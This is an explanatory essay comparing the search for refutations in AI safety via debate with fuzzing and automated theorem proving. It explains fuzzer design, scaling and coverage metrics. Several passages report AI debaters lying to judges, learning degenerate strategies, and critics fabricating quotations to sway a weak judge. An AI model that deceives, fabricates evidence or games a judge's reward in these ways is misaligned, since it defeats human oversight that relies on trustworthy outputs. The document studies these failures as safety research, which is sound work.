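# Finding refutations in AI debate: what fuzzing and automated theorem proving show about searches that miss

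## Why debate depends on finding refutations

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check. Two AI systems argue in front of a judge, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped the training would lead systems to answer honestly, because a dishonest answer gives the opponent something to attack.

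Debate depends heavily on the opponent finding a refutation, meaning an argument or example that shows the claim to be false and that the judge can check. AI debaters have a much shorter record of such searches than software engineers and logicians, who have spent decades building programs that look for inputs that break a program or counterexamples to a conjecture. Engineers and logicians know of many searches that found nothing even though a refutation existed.

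### The game, and the case for honesty

In a debate, two debaters see the same question and each states an answer. Their answers may agree. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum. A single model can play both sides, which is called self-play, and its opponent then improves whenever the model does. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

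Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska. Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who had not thought about passports now knows what matters, without having read every possible argument about either place. Bob also doesn't have to beat every argument Alice makes, because exposing one flaw is enough.

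The case for honesty rests on what the three authors call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Suppose Alice says something false in a debate. She loses if a refutation exists, Bob finds it, and the judge recognises it. The training update then makes her slightly less likely to try that lie again. If any of these three conditions fails, she benefits from the lie.

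For the existence of refutations there is a mathematical argument. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, that is, in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. In a two-move debate about a question q, Alice picks a statement x, Bob picks a reply y, and Alice wins if H(q, x, y) = 1. She has a winning statement exactly when

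∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1.

If that formula is false, every x has some y with H(q, x, y) = 0, and that y is Bob's refutation. Longer debates add more alternations of "there exists" and "for all". With polynomially many moves and optimal play on both sides, debate settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge alone could settle only problems solvable in polynomial time.

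The premise is less certain outside the formal setting, as Irving and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the question is about the outcome of a long simulation with some randomness in each step. Alice can choose the "random" results so that every step looks plausible but the outcome is very improbable, and Irving and colleagues did not believe Bob would generally be able to point to a decisive flaw. They were also unsure about human judges, because people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Only experiments can show whether human judges are good enough.

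### What optimal play takes for granted

Bob's step in the chain follows from the definition of "optimal play" without further argument. The term means that each side makes the best move available, so Bob plays a refutation if one exists. The theorem also allows the debaters unlimited computing power.

One of the paper's examples shows how much that allowance makes possible. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2ⁿ, then gives separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too. Bob names a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and after n rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test for primality. The judge's work is trivial, but Bob has to know which half is wrong at every split.

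Suppose n is 200, and Alice knows the true counts but overstates the total by one and puts the error in one half at each split. The best counting method that Irving and colleagues mention would take Bob on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ steps. If he can run only 2⁴⁰ primality tests, he can check every number in a range of that size, but to reach such a range with the error in it, he must first guess correctly at 160 splits in a row. The chance of that is 2⁻¹⁶⁰, so Bob will almost certainly not find a refutation, even though one exists and the judge would accept it.

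Irving and colleagues call optimal play unachievable for any practical system, and hope that play near the optimum will be honest too. In its post announcing the paper, *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI conceded that it had no theoretical guarantee that self-play would reach the optimum. The paper also describes how training could erode a skill that debate depends on. If both debaters learn to be honest, they may forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. One of them could then go back to lying and win for a while.

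The paper's one experiment mostly avoided this problem. The judge was an image classifier that recognised a handwritten digit from six pixels, which an honest and a lying debater took turns revealing. The honest debater won 88.9% of the games, whereas the same judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. The debaters were tree searches rather than trained models, and they chose each move using 10,000 simulated continuations and full access to the judge. That comes close to giving Bob the best reply, so the result is mainly evidence about whether good replies existed and whether the judge responded to them.

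Later theory accounts for the limits on Bob. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2018 protocol as one for debaters with unlimited computing power; when that power is limited, the protocol runs into obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can feasibly find. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offers protocols in which the honest side wins even with limited computing time, though Li and colleagues note that these protocols cover a narrower class of problems.

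Debate also depends on whether training finds the winning strategy. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) distinguish the claim that training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the game from the claim that a system in such an equilibrium is mostly correct. To support the first claim, they want an exploration guarantee (evidence that the model is not missing strategies that would earn much higher reward), but they say they do not yet know how to get a robust one. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained debaters under a newer protocol whose equilibrium favours honesty, but the debaters learned degenerate strategies instead. The experiments used models of about a billion parameters and at most 100 training iterations, so they are weak evidence about large systems. They do show that rewarding debaters for finding flaws does not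 by itself make them able to find flaws.

### Four statements that are easy to run together

A small false claim helps here. A program contains the expression

1000 / (x² − 61y² − 1)

and Alice claims that it never divides by zero, whatever positive whole numbers x and y may be. Try x = 8 and y = 1: the denominator is 64 − 61 − 1 = 2. Close, but not zero. Someone could try every pair up to a million and never see a zero. The claim is false all the same. With x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980 the denominator is exactly zero, and no smaller pair makes it so.

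Here are four things one might say about Bob's chances against this claim:

1. A refutation exists. It does, and it did before anyone looked.
2. Bob can produce it. Something he is able to do ends with him writing down that pair. If he only ever tries numbers below a thousand, this is false, however long he runs.
3. Bob does produce it within his budget of time and computing power.
4. The judge accepts it. A judge who multiplies the numbers out will. A judge who is impressed by Alice's million clean trials, and skips the multiplication, may not.

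Even with the same claim, refutation and judge, whether Bob finds the refutation within his budget depends heavily on how he searches. If he draws both numbers at random from the range that fits in 32 bits (up to about 4.3 billion) and tries a million pairs a second, he will take more than half a million years on average to find the one pair in that range that refutes the claim. If he instead steps through y = 1, 2, 3 and so on, checking each time whether 61y² + 1 is a perfect square, he will finish in under four minutes at the same speed. With continued fractions, an old technique from number theory, he needs only 22 steps.

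Often one can give only the probability that a searcher finds a flaw when there is one, which is called the searcher's detection rate. Li and colleagues imagine Alice defending a claim that holds if most published papers support it. She says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support, so each random check of a paper on her list exposes her with probability at least 1/4, and ten checks catch her about 94% of the time. If she says instead that 50 papers out of 99 support her, her list may contain only one false entry, and ten checks then find it one time in five.

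In practice, too, finding a flaw is different from getting the judge to accept it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions before a weaker judge. In a side experiment, they held the solver fixed and trained the critic using the true answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the true verdict. Even the first result falls short of producing refutations, because a critic can tell that a solution is wrong without locating the error. A judge may also accept false criticism. With an even weaker judge, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. A critic's win rate is therefore a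 poor measure of how many real flaws it finds.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found a similar pattern in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which tested five pairings of a strong debater with a weaker judge on programming problems and logic puzzles. Adding a critic improved the verdicts in three pairings, where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was not meaningfully better at spotting wrong answers, and the judges did less checking of their own. In one of them, the share of correct verdicts that rested on the judge's own checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. Because both problems occurred together, the experiment doesn't show which one kept the critic from helping.

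Complexity theory is very useful for studying whether refutations exist, and experiments like these are very useful for studying whether judges accept them. Researchers in fuzzing and automated theorem proving have long experience with what a searcher can find, and what it does find before it runs out of time.

### Three older kinds of search

Fuzzing means running a program on very many generated inputs and watching for failures. Any such search has a space of attempts, a way of choosing the next attempt, and an oracle, which decides whether an attempt is a failure. A fuzzer's attempts are inputs, usually strings of bytes, which it generates at random or by altering earlier ones. Its oracle is typically a crash detector. To try to refute Alice's claim, an engineer would write a harness, here a few lines of code that split eight bytes into two numbers and pass them to the function, without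 having to specify what the function is for. The fuzzer would then flip bits, copy bytes and splice in extreme values, millions of times, until a division by zero crashed the program or someone stopped the run.

In property-based testing, the programmer has to write down a property that should hold for every input, such as "for all positive x and y, x² − 61y² is not 1", and a software library generates inputs and checks the property on each. The property is the oracle, so this method can also catch a program that runs smoothly but returns the wrong answer. The programmer also picks or writes the generator that chooses the inputs. Generators are commonly weighted towards small numbers and the ends of the allowed range, where ordinary mistakes tend to occur. For Alice's function, a generator would try values such as 1, 2, 17 and perhaps the largest 32-bit number, and every test would pass.

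Automated theorem proving searches through arguments. A prover starts from a set of statements, applies rules of logic to them, and adds what follows to the set. The attempts are inference steps, a strategy decides which statements to combine next, and the oracle is a proof checker that accepts or rejects the finished derivation. To refute Alice's claim, a prover could assume it and look for a contradiction. There is a theorem that x² − Dy² = 1 has a solution in positive whole numbers whenever D is a whole number that is not a perfect square. If the prover's library contains this theorem, the prover can reach a contradiction in a couple of steps, which refutes Alice's claim without anyone having found a specific x and y that solve the equation. Without the theorem, the prover may keep deriving algebraic statements indefinitely and never reach a contradiction.

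An AI debater has the same three parts. Its attempts are the arguments it can write, its training sets the probability that it writes each one, and its oracle is the judge. The oracle is the part least like a fuzzer's, because a debater can persuade the judge to accept a bad argument.

Suppose Bob studies Alice's claim and finds no refutation. The claim may be true, or it may be false and Bob either couldn't find the refutation or could have found it but looked elsewhere. The best-known remark about this problem is Edsger Dijkstra's, in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1972), that tests of a program serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He knew this was too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* recounts that he accepted in the same essay that a function with finitely many inputs can be shown correct by testing all of them. Even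 Alice's function can be checked this way on 32-bit inputs. Trying every possible y, with one perfect-square test for each, takes a little over an hour at a million tests a second.

Programmers also draw conclusions from much less than that. *dijkstra was only partially correct about testing* (2019), a blog post, defends the practice by comparing a tester to a physicist who drops an apple, sees it fall and learns something about the world. The comparison is fair, but the inference assumes that the untried cases resemble the tried ones. Alice's function passes every test on numbers below a hundred million and is still wrong, and a debater who stands to gain from a lie may look for claims that are false in the same way. Most claims worth debating, such as those about a research plan or a large body of code, have no list of cases that can be checked in full. What can we conclude when a strong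 searcher examines such a claim and finds no refutation?

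## How a fuzzer searches, and what more computing power buys

If a week of fuzzing produces no crash, how much an engineer can conclude depends on which inputs the fuzzer was likely to try. The most popular fuzzers build on earlier inputs that reached a new part of the program. This makes them enormously faster at finding some bugs than fuzzers that choose inputs blindly, but no faster at finding others.

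### The loop

AFL (short for American Fuzzy Lop), its successor AFL++, and libFuzzer, which belongs to the LLVM compiler project, all run variants of one loop. In outline, following AFL++'s *Afl Fuzz Approach* and LLVM's *libFuzzer*, it goes like this:

1. The engineer supplies a few seed inputs, such as small valid images for a program that reads images. An empty file will do.
2. The fuzzer picks a seed from its queue.
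3. It mutates the seed. It may flip bits, add small numbers, overwrite bytes with extreme values, delete or copy blocks, or join parts of two inputs.
4. It runs the program on the mutated input and records which code the run reached.
5. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input for the engineer. If the run reached new code, the input joins the queue as another seed. Otherwise the fuzzer throws the input away.
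6. It goes back to step 2 and carries on until someone stops it.

A blind fuzzer ignores new code and keeps mutating the seeds it began with.

A fuzzer's designers choose what counts as new. AFL adds a few instructions at every branch of the program to record each jump from one block of code to the next, called an edge. A run through blocks A, B, C, D, E and a run through A, B, D, C, E visit the same blocks by different edges, so AFL keeps both inputs. It also counts roughly how often a run takes each edge, so it treats a block running twice instead of once as new, but not a loop running 48 times instead of 47.

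AFL++'s *Technical Details*, an old description of AFL's internals, reports how much this helps on one program, GNU patch, which applies lists of edits to text files. The starting file was dummy text that exercised 163 edges. Blind mutation reached 265 edges, and AFL's full method reached 2,597 in a comparable number of rounds. The best blind input contained the first four bytes of a valid edit list, while AFL built a list with four complete chunks. Another test started from a valid edit list and used only simple, sequential mutations. AFL then reached 2,040 edges and blind mutation 1,409, a smaller gap because the seed already contained much of the structure that AFL had to discover in the first test.

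### Four bytes, one at a time and all at once

A toy program from Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury's *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (2016) makes it possible to calculate the advantage. The program reads four bytes and crashes only on "bad!":

```
if s[0] == 'b'
    if s[1] == 'a'
        if s[2] == 'd'
            if s[3] == '!'
                crash
```

A byte has 256 possible values. A fuzzer that draws all four bytes at random produces "bad!" with probability 1/256⁴, so it needs 4,294,967,296 tries on average.

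Suppose a guided fuzzer starts from "good", and its only mutation puts a random byte in one of the four positions, chosen at random. The chance that it puts a "b" in the first position is 1/4 × 1/256 = 1/1,024. The result, "bood", passes the first check and reaches new code, so the fuzzer keeps it as a seed. Each later step, to "baod", "badd" and then "bad!", also has a 1/1,024 chance per try. If the fuzzer always mutates its newest seed, the four steps take 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 tries on average.

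Picking seeds from the queue at random makes the search slower, because the fuzzer spends some of its tries on old seeds. Each stage takes 1,024 tries for every seed in the queue, and the queue grows from one seed to four, so the total is 1,024 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 10,240 tries. Böhme gives a figure of about 10,000 in a talk for the Never Work in Theory series.

Actual fuzzers change inputs in messier ways. The mutator demonstrated in *Greybox Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook The Fuzzing Book, also inserts and deletes characters and often makes several changes at once. After 30,000 inputs, the blind version had covered two statements of the function and the guided version four. The guided fuzzer's queue held "good", "bo", "baof" and "bad4u", the last of which was one character different from an input that would cause the crash.

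Guided search needs fewer tries because it can find the bytes one at a time, so the tries for each byte add up, whereas blind search has to get every byte right in the same try, so the factors of 256 multiply. With eight bytes instead of four, the guided fuzzer needs 8 × 2,048 = 16,384 tries. Böhme says in his talk that his machine generates four billion inputs in 6.3 seconds, so blind search for four bytes takes only seconds. Blind search for eight bytes at the same speed would take over 800 years.

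Suppose the programmer rewrites the function so that it compares all four bytes with "bad!" in a single step. The program still crashes only on "bad!". But "bad?" now runs exactly the same code as "good", so the fuzzer discards it and the queue never grows. Recording coverage therefore slows the fuzzer without helping it. A mutator that changes one position at a time will never get from "good" to "bad!", and one that replaces all four bytes again needs 4.3 billion tries.

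An engineer can sometimes restore the intermediate steps by splitting a large comparison into smaller ones that the fuzzer can get past one at a time. AFL++'s *README.laf-intel.md* describes an option, off by default, that does this while compiling the program. The idea came from someone who goes by laf-intel. Symbolic execution takes the conditions in the code and solves for an input that satisfies them, instead of guessing. Böhme estimates that it needs about three inputs for the original "bad!" program.

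Coverage can also show partial progress at first and then stop showing it. SWEN90006's *Code Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, from a software testing course, has a version of the program that checks each byte separately, counts the correct ones, and crashes if all four are right. If the fuzzer finds "bood" and keeps building on it, it can reach "bad!" one byte at a time. But it may return to "good" each time and find "bood", "gaod", "godd" and "goo!", each of which takes a new branch. After that, "baod" has two correct bytes, but other inputs have already taken both branches, so a fuzzer that looks only for new branches or edges will discard it. If it changes one position at a time, it can then never reach the crash, although it has tried every correct byte.

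### Spending effort on rarely used paths

AFL's queue usually grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 seeds, so how long the fuzzer works on each one matters. AFLFast, a modified version of AFL built by Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, changes how AFL divides its effort but keeps the same mutations.

Böhme and colleagues model the search as a Markov chain, a random process in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. The states are paths through the program, and pᵢⱼ is the chance that a mutation of the seed for path i produces an input that takes path j. On average, the fuzzer needs 1/pᵢⱼ mutations of that seed to discover path j. That average is 1,024 at every stage of the "bad!" program. In a real program nobody knows the average in advance, and AFL gave each seed a large, fairly constant number of mutations. With 65,536 mutations per seed, it would make 262,144 tries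 on "bad!", where about 4,100 are enough.

AFL also wasted effort because most mutated inputs follow the same few paths. In a ten-minute run on nm, a tool that lists the names defined in a compiled program, AFL generated between 1,000 and 100,000 inputs for each of about 10% of the paths it found, and exactly one input for each of another 30%. The most common paths are often those that reject malformed input. In a hypothetical example from Böhme and colleagues, a mutated valid image has a 90% chance of rejection and a mutated invalid one 99.999%, so mutating the valid image is 10,000 times as likely to produce an input that passes the check. The fuzzer loses little by mutating seeds from the common paths less often, because mutations of other seeds often follow those paths anyway.

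AFLFast's power schedule, the rule that sets how many mutations a seed gets when its turn comes, is

mutations = min( (α/β) × 2ˢ / f , M ).

Here α is AFL's own score for the seed, β is a constant that scales it down, s is the number of times the fuzzer has already chosen the seed, f is the number of inputs that have taken the seed's path, and M is a cap on the number of mutations. Each seed gets few mutations the first time it is chosen, and the number doubles each time after that unless many more inputs have taken its path in the meantime. If two seeds have the same score and have been chosen equally often, but 10 inputs have taken one seed's path and 100,000 have taken the other's, the seed on the rarer path gets 10,000 times as many mutations, provided both are below the cap.

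On nm, AFLFast found six previously unreported vulnerabilities about seven times faster than AFL on average, with individual speed-ups between 3.8 and 14.1. It found three more that AFL missed in all eight of its 24-hour runs. On two of the tools tested, AFLFast also produced at least ten times as many "unique crashes" as AFL, but many of these crashes can come from the same bug. Böhme and colleagues analysed over 1,200 such crashes by hand and listed only twelve separate bugs. On three other tools, neither fuzzer crashed anything in eight six-hour runs. Collaborators who tried both fuzzers on 150 benchmark programs measured an average speed-up of 19 times. In one run on those programs, AFLFast exposed seven errors that AFL missed, and AFL exposed four that AFLFast missed.

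AFLFast uses the same mutations as AFL, so the probabilities pᵢⱼ are also the same, and Böhme and colleagues expect AFL to find the three vulnerabilities it missed if it runs long enough. AFLFast is faster, but it can't produce any input that AFL could never produce.

Ten years later, the preference for rare paths is still taught. In lecture slides from September 2026, Oh (2026) has the fuzzer choose a seed with probability proportional to 1/freqᵃ, where freq is how often inputs have taken the seed's path and a is a constant such as 5. With that value, a seed whose path is taken ten times as often is 100,000 times less likely to be chosen. AFLGo, which The Fuzzing Book also covers, instead favours seeds whose paths run close to particular locations in the code. According to AMD's copy of the *libFuzzer* documentation, that fuzzer's original developers now work on another fuzzer called Centipede.

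### What more machines buy

When a search stops finding bugs, an obvious response is to run it on more machines. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied what this achieves with more than four CPU-years of fuzzing on almost 300 open-source programs. They ran libFuzzer for six hours on 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, and on 25 benchmark programs with known vulnerabilities. They ran AFL for four days on six more programs. They also ran it for three months on one of those six, the XML library libxml2.

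They report that a fuzzer on twice as many machines finds the same bugs in half the time. But each additional bug found in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines by some constant, perhaps two. On the 25 benchmark programs, the number of extra vulnerabilities rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of machines, and so did the amount of newly covered code in most of the libFuzzer experiments. AFL often did worse. On the network analyser Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

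Böhme and Falk calculated the effect of extra machines from their existing records. To represent 512 machines, they divided every time stamp by 512. This method guarantees a proportional speed-up on known bugs, but real machines would do worse because they have to share their discoveries. In a small experiment with real parallel runs, 32 guided fuzzers that didn't share new seeds scaled hardly better than 32 blind ones. The result on how much computing power new bugs require is more informative, because it describes how discoveries thinned out over the actual running time.

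A program with ten bugs is enough to show where that cost comes from. Suppose each try exposes the first bug with probability 10⁻¹, the second with probability 10⁻², and so on down to 10⁻¹⁰ for the tenth, and that these probabilities never change. After n tries the fuzzer has found bug i with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻ⁱ)ⁿ. The expected number of bugs found is the sum

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − 10⁻ⁱ)ⁿ], for i from 1 to 10.

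| Tries | Expected number of bugs found |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.74 |
| 10,000 | 3.74 |
| 100,000 | 4.74 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.74 |
| 10,000,000 | 6.74 |

After a million tries, the fuzzer has almost certainly found the five most common bugs. It has a 63% chance of having found the sixth, about 10% for the seventh and 1% for the eighth. Ten machines make those million tries in a tenth of the time. If they run for the full time instead, they make ten million tries and find, on average, one more bug than a single machine would. A hundred machines running for the full time find two more than a single machine would.

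The factor of ten per bug comes from the spacing of the probabilities. If each bug were half as likely as the one before, each new bug would take about twice as many tries. If all ten bugs had probability one in a million, the pattern would vanish, because a million tries would find 6.3 of them on average and ten million would find practically all ten. Böhme and Falk also note that the pattern doesn't hold for equally likely bugs or for a program with only one bug. They infer from the straight lines in their data that the probabilities of real bugs span many orders of magnitude, and simulations with such a spread produced similar lines.

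The rising effort needed to find each new bug matters in debate too, even though a debater needs only one refutation, because the people who rely on the debate don't know how hard the flaw is to find. For one particular flaw, the chance of finding it grows in proportion to the number of tries while that chance is small. If a million tries give Bob a 0.1% chance, two million give him 0.2%. But suppose the ten probabilities belong to ten false claims with one flaw each. The table then gives the number of false claims that Bob refutes. For a claim picked at random from the ten, making ten times as many tries raises his chance of refuting it by ten percentage points, from 57% at a million tries to 67% at ten million. Whether flaws in arguments vary in difficulty the way bugs in programs do is an empirical question that fuzzing data can't settle.

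### When the search itself improves

All of this assumes that the fuzzer stays the same. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners on Twitter about the result, several objected to this assumption. Cornelius Aschermann replied that the difficulty of a bug isn't fixed, and that with better mutations and feedback, finding it can take orders of magnitude less computing power. Böhme and Falk agree, and conclude that engineers need smarter fuzzers once the existing ones stop finding anything.

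How much an improvement helps depends on whether it makes rare bugs in particular easier to find. If AFLFast's sevenfold speed-up applied equally to every bug in the ten-bug program, it would add 0.85 of a bug, the same as using seven times as many machines. Splitting the comparison in the "bad!" program helps far more, because it reduces the average number of tries needed to find that bug from 4.3 billion to about 4,100, roughly a millionfold. A change of that size would raise a bug's probability from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁴, and a fuzzer finds a bug with that probability within seconds or minutes.

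The improved fuzzer then has its own easy and hard bugs, and adding machines again brings diminishing returns. AFL's three-month run on libxml2 may be an example of this within a single search. Coverage grew along one straight line, rose suddenly, and then grew along another. Böhme and Falk don't say what caused the rise, but we would expect one if the fuzzer got past an obstacle and reached a lot of new code.

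Symbolic execution tries fewer inputs than a blind fuzzer but takes longer on each. It needs about three inputs to find "bad!", while a blind fuzzer as fast as Böhme's finds it in about 6.3 seconds, so symbolic execution is slower overall if it spends more than about two seconds on each input. On a hundred machines, the blind fuzzer needs only 63 milliseconds. But it has no chance of getting past an eight-byte comparison, so even a very slow solver is better there. Extra computing power can therefore make up for a crude method on shallow bugs, but deep bugs require a better method.

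### Partial progress in a debate

Debate has an oracle in the judge, but the basic game has no equivalent of coverage. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to pick the half with the wrong count at 160 splits in a row, much like the fuzzer facing a single four-byte comparison. He loses whether he makes a mistake at the first split or the last, so he can't learn from a loss where he went wrong. If someone told him after each split whether he had picked correctly, 160 guesses would be enough. But that person would need the counts that Bob can't compute.

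Suppose training rewards only the final verdict. If Bob writes a valid refutation with probability 2⁻³² per debate, the same as a blind guess at "bad!", then a million debates have about a 0.02% chance of containing even one, so training will almost certainly have no valid refutation to reinforce. Bob then learns only from debates he won in other ways, perhaps with objections that merely sounded good. If his chance is instead one in a hundred, the same million debates contain about 10,000 valid refutations, and the verdict alone may be enough feedback.

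Rewarding wins also pushes the search in the opposite direction from AFLFast. Training makes Bob more likely to repeat arguments that have already won. An unusual line of attack that has never worked gets less and less effort, even if it is the only one that would expose the flaw. To counter this, trainers could reward Bob for trying kinds of argument that he seldom uses, but they would need a way to distinguish a new kind of argument from an old one in new words. A fuzzer can distinguish new behavior from old with little computation, because it can compare the edges that each run takes.

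One possible substitute for coverage is the judge's confidence after each turn, which is easy to record but measures persuasion. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, a critic facing a weak judge made up quotations, and a reward for moving the judge's confidence could encourage such fabrication. AFL's coverage signal is safer because it comes from running the program, so it doesn't depend on persuading anyone. AFL also uses the signal only to decide which inputs to mutate next, so a misleading signal wastes time but doesn't produce a false crash. A reward in training changes what the debater argues, so a misleading one can produce a debater that earns the reward but is bad at finding flaws.

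Planted errors look more promising. If trainers insert a mistake into a long proof, they know where it is and can give Bob some credit for naming the right chapter before he can name the right line. This makes the search more like checking "bad!" one byte at a time. But Bob then practises only on mistakes that people thought of inserting.

Debaters have one advantage over an ordinary fuzzer, which starts each new program with little more than its seeds. A trained model keeps what it learned from earlier claims, so the intermediate steps can be spread across several claims. Trainers could start with false claims whose flaws Bob finds one time in ten and move on to harder ones as he improves, as if a fuzzer could practise on programs that crash on "b" and then "ba". The verdict might then be the only reward he needs. This can work only if the skill transfers and the flaws that matter have easier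 versions. If a flaw has no easier version, a debater rewarded only for the verdict gets no sign that it is close.

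## What coverage measures and how bugs escape it

After a week of fuzzing without a crash, an engineer usually looks at coverage, which measures what parts of the program the inputs have run. Low coverage is bad because a fuzzer can't find a bug in code it never runs. High coverage is harder to interpret. Alice's function from the first section, 1000 / (x² − 61y² − 1), has no branches, so a single test with x = 8 and y = 1 gives 100% coverage. The function still divides by zero for another pair of numbers, and finding that pair wouldn't change the coverage.

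### What the different measures count

Here is a program with one decision in it:

```
size = 100
if short:
    size = 10
result = total / (size - padding)
```

Statement coverage is the share of statements that have run at least once. One run with `short` true executes all four lines, so it reaches 100% without testing the program with `short` false. Branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision, so it also requires a run with `short` false. Edge coverage, which AFL++, libFuzzer and most other popular fuzzers use, counts the jumps between blocks of code. For this program, the same two runs reach 100% on all three measures. If `padding` is 0 in both, neither run fails, but the program still divides by zero when `padding` is 10 or 100, depending on `short`.

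Edge coverage also loses some information about order. *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, a GitHub Security Lab post, describes a program built from plugins that read and change the same variables. Suppose a main loop calls plugin P and then plugin Q. The run goes from the loop to P and back, then to Q and back. Calling Q first uses the same four edges, so the fuzzer records no new coverage, even if the program ends up in a different state.

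Context-sensitive coverage also records what ran just before each edge. AFL++ can combine the edge with either the chain of function calls that led to it or the last N locations in the code. With N = 2, the fuzzer can distinguish "P then Q" from "Q then P".

The chain of calls can matter too. Ormandy (2021), a researcher at Google's Project Zero, gives the example of a program with a 128-byte buffer and a command "foo" that writes as many bytes to it as the input specifies, even if they don't fit. A second command, "bar", calls the same code but always writes exactly 128 bytes. Running "bar" covers everything that "foo" covers and a little more, so when the fuzzer trims its queue, it keeps the "bar" input and discards the "foo" input, the only one that could lead to the bug. A fuzzer that records the chain of calls keeps both.

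Value coverage records which values a variable has taken. A 32-bit variable has 4.3 billion possible values, so testers usually group them into ranges and count each range once. In the four-line program, a fuzzer using value coverage would treat a new range for `padding` as progress, and narrow ranges would lead it towards 10 and 100. Value coverage would be much less useful on Alice's function, because small changes to the near miss x = 8 and y = 1 don't bring the fuzzer close to the ten-digit number that solves the equation.

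A coverage percentage also depends on how much code there is. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, analysed the records of 878 projects in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service. In one of them, the encryption library mbedtls, the fuzzers ran a nearly constant number of lines over 2,247 coverage reports, but the coverage percentage fell steadily because the developers kept adding code.

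### From running the code to noticing the failure

A fuzzer finds a bug only if four things happen:

1. **Reach:** an input makes the program run the faulty code.
2. **Trigger:** the values at that moment put the program into a wrong state.
3. **Show:** the wrong state leads to a failure that something outside could observe, such as a crash or a wrong answer.
4. **Notice:** the oracle recognises the failure.

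The chance that one input gets through all four stages is

P(find) = P(reach) × P(trigger | reach) × P(show | trigger) × P(notice | show),

where P(trigger | reach) means the chance that an input triggers the bug if it reaches the code, and so on. Statement, branch and edge coverage measure only the first stage. They don't even measure how large P(reach) is, because one visit to a line counts as much as a million. A covered line has P(reach) above zero, and its coverage gives no information about the other three factors.

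GitHub gives an example from a simple web server. One line divides by 2 × 2,156 − `padding`, and the client sets `padding`. The division fails only when `padding` is 4,312. The fuzzer ran the function containing this line 1,910 times and found nothing. If it had drawn `padding` at random from all 32-bit numbers, 1,910 runs would have had about a 1 in 2.2 million chance of including that value.

A program can also enter a wrong state and leave it without failing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-year-old defect of this kind in the operating system OpenBSD. When another computer confirmed which bytes it had received, OpenBSD checked that the end of the range was valid but didn't check the start. This was usually harmless, because confirming bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as confirming bytes 1 to 10. The missing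 check could crash the system only in combination with a second defect.

Engineers expose more bugs by compiling the program with a sanitizer, which inserts extra checks. AddressSanitizer, the best known, stops the program as soon as it reads or writes memory outside the area it is supposed to use. Without it, the program might overwrite a few unimportant bytes and keep running. Each check adds a branch with two sides, one that continues the program and one that stops it. If a fuzzer covered every branch, including both sides of these, it would have found every bug that the sanitizer can detect. But no input makes a correct program take the "stop" side, so if that side is uncovered, the program may be correct or may have a bug that no input has triggered yet.

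### Whether more coverage means more bugs found

In practice, engineers use coverage to judge fuzzers that have found nothing. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, tested whether this works. They ran ten fuzzers, including AFL, AFLFast and libFuzzer, on 24 programs. Each fuzzer had 20 runs of 23 hours on each program, for a total of about 13 CPU-years. The fuzzers produced 341,595 bug reports, which the researchers grouped automatically into 409 and then by hand into 235 distinct bugs. They had picked program versions with many known bugs, but in seven programs hardly any fuzzer found a bug, so they analyzed only the other 17.

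As a fuzzer covered more code, it found more bugs. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.91, where 1 means they always rise together. The researchers also ranked the ten fuzzers on each program, once by coverage and once by the number of bugs found. The correlation between these two rankings was only about 0.5, and 0.38 when the runs were stopped after an hour.

An invented example shows how both results can hold:

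| Hours | Fuzzer A: branches | Fuzzer A: bugs | Fuzzer B: branches | Fuzzer B: bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 1 | 5,200 | 1 |
| 6 | 5,500 | 3 | 5,900 | 2 |
| 23 | 5,800 | 6 | 6,300 | 4 |

For each fuzzer taken separately, branches covered and bugs found rise together, with a rank correlation of 1. Yet A finds more bugs than B while covering fewer branches, perhaps because it runs the same code with a wider range of values. Neither count can fall during a run, so some of the correlation comes from time passing, and the 0.91 is weaker evidence for coverage than it looks.

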